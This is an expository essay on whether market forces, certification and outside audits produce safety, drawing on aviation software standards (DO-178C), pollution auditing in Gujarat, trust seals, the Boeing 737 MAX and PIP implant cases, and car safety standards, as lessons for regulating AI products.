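Customers could change the decision by paying more for a safer product, but *V* is zero in this example because they can't see the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI supply chain and finds that a developer selling to other companies may also not collect all that safety is worth to them. The cost of delay is larger when a rival is about to launch, and in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be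 impossible to reconcile with safety. But Askell and colleagues note that being first isn't always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so *D* could be small.

An approval gate changes *V* substantially. Suppose a regulator won't allow the agent on the market without the safeguard, and the developer expects the agent to earn $40 million after any damages. Without the safeguard, the developer would sell nothing, so *V* is the full $40 million. The damages term drops out because an agent that nobody uses causes no accidents. The developer compares $40 million with $2.5 million and adds the safeguard, even if it doesn't fear being sued. The delay may also cost it less, because its rivals have to pass the same gate.

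The same arithmetic implies two limits to the gate. First, if the agent would earn only $2 million, the developer abandons it, and people who would have benefited from it go without. Second, *V* rises only for safeguards that the regulator demands. For anything the regulator doesn't check, the developer still compares $1 million with $2.5 million.

### How much quality buyers pay for

The example treats the safeguard as something a developer either adds or leaves out, but most qualities come in degrees. Regnell, Berntsson Svensson and Olsson (2008), in *Supporting roadmapping of quality requirements*, developed a model called QUPER to help companies decide how much quality to aim for. It assumes that the benefit of a quality rises unevenly, with three breakpoints that divide the scale into four ranges:

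- **Useless:** the quality is so low that the market won't accept the product.
- **Useful:** people will buy the product, but this quality gives them no reason to prefer it.
- **Competitive:** the quality is good enough to win customers from rivals.
- **Excessive:** further improvement makes no practical difference to the benefit.

In an example from one of Regnell's talks, recorded in *quper model for better requirements* (2009), a mobile phone goes from useless to useful once it starts up within one minute. Costs are uneven too, since a company may get a large improvement from cheap software changes but have to redesign the product to get the next small one.

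In *Introducing Support for Release Planning of Quality Requirements* (2008), Berntsson Svensson, Olsson and Regnell tried the benefit side of the model at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and interviewed the leaders of four technical areas. One leader recalled that, before the trial, the team had held back a feature because its quality seemed too low, without knowing what the market would accept or how well competitors did. All four thought the model might make their hardest estimates more accurate. Four opinions from one company are weak evidence, and the trial concerned performance, which engineers can measure on a rival's phone as easily as on their own.

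The model fits rare harms badly because it defines benefit by user experience and market value. At one leak per 100,000 conversations, the limit set for the online shop's agent, a customer who has 50 conversations a year would see a leak about once in 2,000 years. If the developer makes leaks ten times rarer, the customer won't notice, so the improvement looks excessive. But across the shop's million conversations a month, the same improvement prevents about 108 leaks a year. Most of the benefit goes to the people whose data would have leaked, and the curve omits that benefit unless those people are customers of the shop and know about the risk.

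The breakpoints are also hard to find for rare harms. A company can ask buyers how long they will wait for a phone to start, but it may learn only after a scandal how many leaks they will tolerate. An approval gate removes some of this guesswork. If a regulator sets a maximum leak rate, any product that exceeds it is useless in QUPER's sense, however much customers like it.

### Is reputation enough?

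A company that expects to be in business for decades has good reason to avoid scandal even if nobody can sue it. Askell and colleagues accept that companies should take the value of safety into account if they plan far enough ahead and deal repeatedly with the same customers and regulators. The leading AI developers are famous, and much of their income comes from customers who can cancel.

In the worked example, the safeguard's expected benefit to the developer's reputation would have to exceed $1.5 million to change the decision. The safeguard prevents an accident 1% of the time, and people would trace 40% of accidents to the developer, so each traced accident would have to cost it more than $375 million in future profit. The public may blame a company on weaker evidence than a court would accept, and if people always knew whose agent was responsible, the threshold would fall to $150 million.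 A developer that earns billions could easily lose that much, so the objection is strong when the developer is large and well known.

The threat of a ruined reputation has much less force for a small company. Suppose a developer is liable for a $500 million loss but can pay only half of it, because everything it owns, including its good name, is worth $250 million. A court judgment for the full amount would already take all of that, so the developer would have nothing more to lose from a ruined reputation.

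Reputation also depends on customers finding out about the harm and caring about it. They may not leave over an injury to a stranger, particularly if the product still works well for them. They may also blame AI in general instead of one company. Akerlof describes markets in which buyers judge each product by the average for the whole group, so the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. If customers learn which products are safe only from accidents, they may learn too late to avoid irreversible harm.

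The argument on both sides is mostly theoretical. Askell and colleagues don't measure how many customers AI companies lose after an accident, and they cite research suggesting that the link between safety failures and reputation is more complicated than the theory assumes. They do describe how Microsoft called in 2018 for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition. They explain that without regulation or liability, such safeguards may not pay for themselves, even for a company that wants to protect its reputation. Microsoft was one of the best-known technology companies and still asked for regulation, although a large company can also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford.

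## How does certification force safety in aviation?

A new airliner may not carry passengers until an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves its design, including its software. Governments require this approval rather than relying on aircraft makers' desire to protect their reputations.

Most makers of aircraft software seek approval through DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA completed in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as one acceptable way to comply with the safety regulations. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in every applicable respect.

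### From hazard to approval

Suppose a company plans to write ordinary software that chooses the right checklist when a cockpit warning light comes on. Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the ways the function could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. If the screen stays blank, the pilots use the paper checklists and lose a little time. If the screen shows the checklist for the wrong engine, they might shut down the engine that still works.

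The worst effect that a software failure could have determines how much evidence the company must produce. DO-178C has five assurance levels, and its annex lists the objectives for each. An objective is a result that the company must achieve and document, such as requirements that testers can verify.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
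| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the engineers class the wrong-engine failure as hazardous, because the pilots have other instruments that would reveal the mistake. The software then has to meet Level B.

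The biggest increase in work comes between Levels D and C. At Level D, the company mainly shows that the finished program meets the high-level requirements. From Level C upward, it must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and check every step between them and the code. Level B has only seven more objectives than Level C, but it requires independent checks of many results that a Level C team may check itself, such as whether the code complies with the low-level requirements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what each level adds.

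Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking, though that person can work for the same company. *Challenges in Flexible Safety-Critical Software Development* (Holmén Notander, Höst and Runeson, 2013) reports interviews with five engineers at four companies. In these interviews, a safety manager at an aerospace firm said that nobody there could both produce and review the same item, so the firm kept track of who had done what.

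The levels also differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose one line opens the left-engine fire checklist if the left fire alarm is on and the left engine is running. At Level C, the tests must run every line at least once. At Level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. Two tests would do that here, one with the alarm on and one with it off, both with the engine running. If a bug made the engine condition always true, both tests would still pass. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and testing the engine condition this way would expose the bug.

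Throughout the project, the company keeps records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can also follow these links back from a piece of code to find out why it exists. If programmers add a requirement that doesn't follow from the higher-level requirements, they must report it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

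The authority and its representatives review software while it is still being developed. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 certification experts, eight of whom worked with DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Evaluators visit early and often, about three times a year on average according to one expert, and more often when the software is more critical. The other ten experts worked with Common Criteria, a standard for the security of IT products. Companies often seek Common Criteria certification only after they have finished a product and learned that some customers require it. By then, evaluators have little power to change the design. Aircraft makers know from the start that they will need approval, so they plan for it.

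One evaluator described the authority's position as "unless you provide the evidence, you won't get the certification". The FAA's guidance calls for a company to satisfy all the objectives for its software's level and to hand over any supporting data on request. Software that works perfectly can therefore be denied certification if evidence is missing. Under DO-178C, the people who want to launch have to show that they did the work, whereas in a company without an approval gate, an engineer who wants to delay a launch usually has to show that something is wrong.

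Approval also depends on what the software is used for. If the company developed a program to Level C and wants to reuse it in a Level B function, the FAA expects the company to bring the evidence up to Level B first, even if the code doesn't change.

### A threshold without a failure rate

Software teams often can't quantify how safe a product should be. DO-178C gets around this problem without solving it. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test computer. Ferreira and colleagues note that people in the field now broadly accept that software can't reach the failure probabilities hoped for in early standards.

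DO-178C instead defines its threshold by the evidence a team must produce. Two auditors can agree on whether a team reviewed its requirements and tested every decision in the code, even though neither can calculate how often the program will fail. This gives managers a definite target to budget for. But this approach assumes that careful work produces safe software, and Holloway and Graydon found that the standard seldom explains why a given set of objectives is enough.

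The method also depends heavily on good requirements, because a team can meet every objective and still build a dangerous product if the requirements are wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for instance, the flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) argues that DO-178C and similar standards lag behind the state of the art in their rules for specifying systems and analysing hazards. It cites an estimate that specification errors make up 44% of the causes of incidents involving safety-critical software.

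Certification also doesn't guarantee that teams will quantify their quality requirements. *Industrial challenges with quality requirements in safety critical software systems* examined 980 requirements from two projects at a company that builds such systems. A high percentage were quality requirements, but most of those were not quantified. Ambiguous requirements led to misunderstandings with customers and to serious costs late in the projects. These teams took quality more seriously than the Spanish architects who wrote nothing down, but they had some of the same trouble measuring it.

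### The price of evidence

The available cost estimates come from companies that sell compliance help. *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014), a consultant's paper, estimates that the previous version, DO-178B, raised costs by 20–40% and warns that DO-178C can raise them more. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives a range of 25–40% of a project's cost. Both estimates depend on what the company would have done anyway, since a careful team already does much of the required testing.

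Certification would add $2.5–4 million to the cost of a $10 million software project, based on IBM's figures. An aircraft maker will pay that without much debate because it can't sell the aircraft without certification.

Some of the money pays for work that engineers would skip if they could. A safety manager at an automation company told Holmén Notander and colleagues that linking requirements to code took a lot of time and labor, and that the company probably wouldn't do it if its safety standard didn't require it. The company makes controllers for industrial plants, where a fault can be dangerous, but that danger was apparently not enough motivation. The broader interview studies lacked this kind of evidence, though it is only one person's guess about a standard other than DO-178C. The aerospace manager also found the task time-consuming but described it as a well-integrated part of the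 work.

Managers in certified industries still try to save money. At one of the four companies, certification didn't stop them from pushing for shortcuts and cutting key staff, but doing so later made it harder for the company to certify larger changes.

The need for evidence can also lead developers to use better methods. DO-178C experts told Ferreira and colleagues that the cost of certification had pushed developers to build models of their requirements and check them before writing code, which reduced later rework. But some evaluators didn't know these techniques, so developers had to explain them and persuade the evaluators that the software was still safe.

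Certification also discourages frequent updates. The automation manager explained that the cost of certification depends more on the number of releases than on the size of each change, so combining many changes into one release is cheaper. That leaves more time for testing but may delay safety improvements.

### What stands behind the gate

Aircraft makers face commercial pressure as well as the regulator's veto. An airline that buys an unsafe aircraft may lose the aircraft, its crew and many of its customers. Passengers can refuse to fly even though they can't inspect the software. The people most at risk therefore have some influence over the sale, unlike a stranger whose address leaks from an online shop. Investigators recover flight recorders and publish the causes of crashes, so a maker can seldom expect its faults to go untraced. Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners, and after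 a crash the public usually knows which of them made the aircraft.

Besides approving products, the FAA certifies the people and practices involved in designing, building, maintaining and operating aircraft, and helps set the rules for flying them, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

Aviation thus meets most of the conditions under which economists expect a company to take care. The main exception is that an airline can't see a rare software fault before it buys an aircraft, and certification probably matters most there. Because the other conditions also encourage care, aviation's record can't show what certification would achieve alone. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that civilian aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people since powered flight began, but that the recent risk of dying on a US airline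 is almost zero. Better engines, training and air traffic control account for part of that improvement.

It is less clear how well the system withstands competition. Experts interviewed by Ferreira and colleagues said that aircraft take three to five years to develop, and that makers know they can't rush one to market by skipping certification. But makers still compete on price and delivery dates, which gives managers a reason to press for the easier answer wherever the rules require judgement. One such judgement is how severe a failure would be, and a lower severity rating can remove dozens of objectives. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

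### Why learned components don't fit

Aviation has been slow to use AI to fly aircraft. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) found that AI use centred on the cabin and non-critical tasks, while functions that operate the aircraft faced stringent certification. Certification has so far kept risky AI out of the cockpit partly by keeping most AI out, which also has a downside. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, mention tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. A system that did this well could prevent accidents.

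Suppose the checklist company wants its product to handle several warnings at once, where the right choice depends on the pattern of warnings. It trains a neural network on thousands of simulated emergencies. Several parts of DO-178C are hard to apply to this network.

First, nobody can link a requirement to a line of code. No single line tells the network to show the left-engine checklist in a certain situation, because the network's behavior depends on many thousands of weights that each affect many situations. For the same reason, nobody can usefully tell an auditor what a particular weight is for.

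Code coverage tests also lose their value for neural networks. A network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing a single emergency may run nearly every line. The company could report complete coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network handles other emergencies.

With a neural network, most of what would normally be in the requirements is in the training data instead. If the simulated emergencies used for training include few electrical fires at night, the network may handle those badly, and reviewing the code won't reveal the problem. A trained network with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same input every time, although engineers sometimes blame unpredictability on AI being "non-deterministic". It is harder to predict what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

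Finally, retraining a neural network undermines the usual way of approving software changes. When a company modifies ordinary software, it analyses which parts the change affects and reuses the evidence for the rest. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the company may have no evidence it can reuse.

### What regulators want instead

EASA's approach is to examine the data and the learning process as well as the finished program, as it explained in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A company should define the system's intended function and, much as car makers do, its operational domain. It should show that its data represent the conditions in that domain, and that the model performs well enough on cases outside its training data and when inputs are disturbed. After approval, it should watch for declining performance and for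 changes in the data the system receives.

For the checklist network, the domain might be one type of aircraft, a fixed list of warnings, and every phase of flight from take-off to landing. The company would need enough examples of each warning in each phase, including rare combinations, and would have to set some aside for testing. It would also have to explain how pilots can recognize and override a bad choice, since EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

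EASA also sorts AI by the role it leaves to people. At Level 1 the network would suggest a checklist, and at Level 2 it could act on its choice while the pilots supervised. At Level 3 it could act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the letters in DO-178C, which rank how severe a failure would be. A system that only gives advice can still contribute to a crash if pilots trust it too much.

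None of this is yet a complete set of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA didn't include a second proposal in the list of recent work it gave the September conference. In June, it had released a draft of its final planned concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. It took comments on the draft until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

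The industry's own standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlined what a standard for machine learning would need. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is not due until June 2027.

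This pace is normal for aviation. In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE approved the committee that wrote DO-178C, and regulators recognized the document in 2013. Until a standard for learned components is in force, a company that wants to fly such a component must agree with the regulator on what evidence would be enough, which makes the cost hard to predict.

### Fixed uses and open-ended models

The checklist network is a learned system, but it has a known purpose. General-purpose models add a difficulty, because DO-178C begins with a function and a list of the ways it could fail. The same language model could recommend films to passengers, summarize maintenance records or advise pilots during a fire. A failure would not affect safety in the first case but could be catastrophic in the last. An assurance level can therefore be assigned only to a particular use of the model.

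One solution is to certify each use of a language model separately. An aircraft maker could restrict the model to choosing from a list of approved checklists, and add ordinary software that rejects any checklist for an engine with no active warning. Engineers could then list the remaining failures and concentrate their evidence on the checking software, which is simpler than the model. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

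An aviation authority can keep a model out of the cockpit, which would protect the aircraft but may do little to change the model. Aircraft makers often pay a premium for safety evidence from their suppliers, and makers of the most critical software tend to avoid outside components, as Ferreira and colleagues found. The developer of a large language model may not want to share its training data with an avionics company, whose business is worth little to it. It could give up that market and go on selling the same model elsewhere, so the authority has little influence over how the model behaves in a chatbot.

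A regulator could instead try to certify the general-purpose model for every use at once. It would then have to assign a level based on the worst possible outcome, which might be help with a biological weapon. Level A for everything would be enormously expensive, and most of its objectives would be irrelevant, because a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions is not malfunctioning. Aviation's hazard analysis deals mainly with equipment failures and crew mistakes, and much less with users who deliberately try to cause harm.

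Even though AI models have open-ended uses, a regulator could name a few grave hazards, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and require evidence about each. It could also copy the parts of aviation's method that don't depend on a fixed function: early audits, checks by someone other than the author, records of every change, and a rule that blocks release when evidence is missing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation for developers of the most advanced models that draws on liability frameworks from aviation software, nuclear energy, cybersecurity and healthcare. Such rules would give the regulator definite requirements to enforce, but it would still have to decide how much evidence is enough for hazards that airlines have never faced.

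## When does outside checking produce safety and when only paperwork?

A rule that blocks a release when evidence is missing protects people only if the evidence is accurate. Aviation's record can't show how much outside checks achieve on their own. Two studies from other fields give clearer evidence because the kind of check each company faced was random.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court there had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator.

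Strict rules barred auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

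- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the colleges reported 59%. The table compares the two systems across all pollutants.

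| Readings above the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Reported by the auditors | 16% | 33% |

Assuming auditors seldom reported a clean factory as dirty, they reported about 35% of violations under the old system and about 85% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

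The factories under the new system also polluted less, on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories about six months after the last audit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

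The size of the violation probably explains this pattern, because it affected how often the regulator imposed harsh penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Suppose such a penalty costs a factory $50,000 and cleaning up costs $20,000. For one of the dirtiest factories, an honest report means an expected loss of $35,000. If auditors report only 35% of violations, the expected loss falls to about $12,000, so the factory keeps polluting. If they report 85%, it is about $30,000, so the factory cleans up. A factory just over the limit has an expected loss of only about $4,000, even with the more honest auditors.

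The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water.

### Random inspections in California

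Every factory in the Gujarat study was supposed to have an audit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested whether an inspection makes a difference at all, by comparing 409 California workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit after an accident or complaint, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

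Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the uninspected ones. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or business survival, though a study of this size could miss small effects.

This is good evidence that a visit from a public inspector can make a workplace safer, but it doesn't show whether employers responded to fines, advice or the fear of another visit. The effect was also modest, since a group of workplaces that would otherwise have had 100 injuries would still have had 91.

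### Why dubious websites want trust seals

Some checks are voluntary, and companies pay for them to impress customers. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* examined the privacy seals that the company TRUSTe awarded to websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, according to ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

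Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of Akerlof's used-car market. Here it means that the worst sites have the most to gain from a seal. Suppose there are 10,000 websites, of which 400 are dubious:

1. Most honest sites don't need a seal to win visitors' trust, so only 5% of them apply, which is 480 sites.
2. Dubious sites need to borrow a good reputation, so 15% of them apply, which is 60 sites.
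3. The certifier mainly reads privacy policies, which a dubious site can write as well as an honest one. It rejects a tenth of each group.
4. It certifies 432 honest sites and 54 dubious ones. About 11% of the certified sites are dubious, compared with less than 4% of the rest.

Visitors who rely on the seal are then worse off than visitors who avoid it. If the certifier instead tested how sites behave and rejected nine in ten dubious applicants, only about 1% of certified sites would be dubious. But it may have little reason to do that because, as Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, certifiers may earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in the comparison.

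TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. But the certifier in the example rejects almost as many, and its seal is still misleading because the certifier rejects the wrong sites. A better defense is that TRUSTe's standards covered privacy, and a site can respect its visitors' privacy while offering them harmful downloads. Edelman's comparison also can't show whether the seal made any site worse. The changes TRUSTe required may have improved the sites it certified, even if those sites were worse than average to begin with.

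### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers must get their planes certified, but the 737 MAX passed certification, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). It developed the MAX as a new version of the 737, which thousands of pilots could already fly. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. According to Fortune (2020), MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as the previous 737, and in each crash a single faulty sensor set it off.

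Simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Boeing therefore had a strong reason not to present MCAS as something new that pilots had to learn. In 2016 it asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

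The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who checked designs and approved documents on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Delegation is legal and long established, but it left the FAA dependent on what these employees passed on. Two important facts didn't reach the people who needed them:

- **The software's power:** Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
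- **The pilots' reactions:** Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test but didn't report it to the FAA.

The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both concluded that the certification was "compliant". FAA engineers with all the facts might not have demanded a safer design, but they would have known which assumption to question.

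### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed certification to sell breast implants in the EU. The law let it choose its certifier, and it picked the German company TÜV Rheinland. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap homemade gel instead of the approved silicone. It sold almost a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and an estimated 400,000 women were victims. TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. A French public regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after the implants had begun to rupture unusually often.

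PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud years earlier. In 2004, the company bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but didn't add fake purchases of approved gel. Staff hid the homemade gel only when they heard an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would probably have revealed it.

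TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). On the facts before that court, TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, but French judges found that its auditors had reviewed the purchasing department. If so, the auditors had access to the evidence and didn't compare the amount of gel with the number of implants.

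TÜV argued that it had followed the rules and that tracking down fraud was not its role, NDTV reported in 2021. It also told the French courts that the comparison was complicated because PIP bought many materials and kept stocks. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. Some courts cleared TÜV. The EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine business records, but that they had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

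PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so the victims sued the certifier, TÜV. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), held TÜV liable and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women. In 2023, France's highest civil court confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties but sent other issues back to a lower court, including which implants TÜV was responsible for.

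### What separates useful checks from paperwork

The factories under Gujarat's old system, the websites with seals, PIP and Boeing all paid the people who checked them. This gives the checker a reason to be lenient, but it can't fully explain bad checks. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company doesn't hire the auditor directly, and the AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors fit the same pattern. Some of these audits are presumably honest, perhaps because the auditor has a reputation to protect. None of the rulings on PIP depended on showing that TÜV was lenient with a paying client, and an auditor paid from a public fund could also have announced its visits and overlooked the missing gel.

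Outside checking is more likely to produce safety when **the checker sees raw evidence**, and the two disasters strongly support this condition. The crucial facts, a pilot's reaction time and a year without gel purchases, were both in the company's own records. A checker who relies on the company's summary will usually miss such facts. Unannounced visits also help, because a company that knows the date can prepare.

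The evidence that publishing results makes outside checking more effective is weaker. Gujarat's auditors reported only to the regulator and the factory, and pollution still fell. Publication probably matters more when only customers can punish a bad result. Even then, it helps only if the results are accurate; publishing TÜV's findings on PIP would have falsely reassured patients.

**For outside checking to produce safety, both the company and the checker need something to lose.** In Gujarat, honest audits changed the behavior of factories that faced severe penalties but had little effect on the others. The auditors already risked losing their certification, but the threat was weak because hardly anyone repeated their measurements.

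These conditions depend on one another, so adopting only one is risky. Duflo and colleagues point out that repeating some measurements does little good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and that assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work.

### Does a good checker need to be close to the industry?

The usual argument for letting a company do some of the checking is that its engineers know the product best, as Boeing's engineers understood the MAX better than anyone at the FAA could have. A regulator can't easily hire specialists in every part of an aircraft, and some of the evaluators Ferreira and colleagues asked about didn't know the latest engineering methods. Randomly assigning auditors may work less well for complicated software than for factory waste water, which is much simpler to measure, because a new auditor could spend most of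 the first year learning how the software works.

But lack of expertise doesn't explain the failures with the MAX or PIP. A Boeing pilot had recognized the danger of a false MCAS activation, but the information stayed inside the company. To catch PIP, an auditor only had to notice that the company had bought no approved gel for a year. A regulator can use a company's engineers to analyse a system and still insist on receiving their test results directly.

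Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial accounting. Auditors would then have time to build expertise without depending on the client for their next contract. Long contact is also a risk, since psychological research suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests struggle to stay impartial even when they mean to be honest. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, too short to show whether auditors on longer assignments would keep reporting honestly.

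## What happens when the same technology falls on either side of a legal line?

Cars and medicine allow a rough comparison between AI products that need approval and similar ones that don't. In California, a company needs a permit to run a car that drives with nobody at the wheel, but not to sell a car that steers itself while a driver supervises. Under US law, software that estimates blood pressure is a medical device if its maker sells it for diagnosing hypertension, but may not be one if the maker sells it for fitness. The products in each pair also differ in who uses them and how, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the law.

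### How car makers grade hazards

No US authority approves a new car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that it meets federal safety standards, which cover little of its software. Most of the industry also follows ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Under that standard, engineers list what could go wrong with each function, then rate every hazard on three scales.

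| Scale | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad could the injuries be? | S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often is the car in a situation where the fault would matter? | E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Could the driver or others avoid the harm? | C1 (at least 99% of drivers could) to C3 (fewer than 90% could) |

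The three numbers can be added to find the hazard's automotive safety integrity level. A total of 10 gives level D, which requires the most evidence, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Aviation uses the opposite order, with Level A the strictest.

Suppose a fault could make a car steer into oncoming traffic. The crash could kill people (S3), and cars spend much of their time on two-way roads (E4). If the manufacturer expects at least 90% of drivers to correct the steering in time, it rates controllability C2, and the total is 9. In a driverless taxi nobody can take over, so the rating is C3 and the total is 10. The manufacturer therefore needs less evidence about the same fault when a driver is supervising, based on an assumption about how people behave. Boeing made a similar assumption when it expected pilots to react within about four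 seconds.

US law doesn't require anyone to follow ISO 26262, but suppliers have little choice because car makers write the standard into their contracts. A company that makes steering controllers can lose the order if it can't show compliance. After a crash, the victim's lawyers can also present the standard in court as a description of what careful manufacturers do, and a company that ignored it has to explain why. Following the standard helps a company's defense but doesn't guarantee a win.

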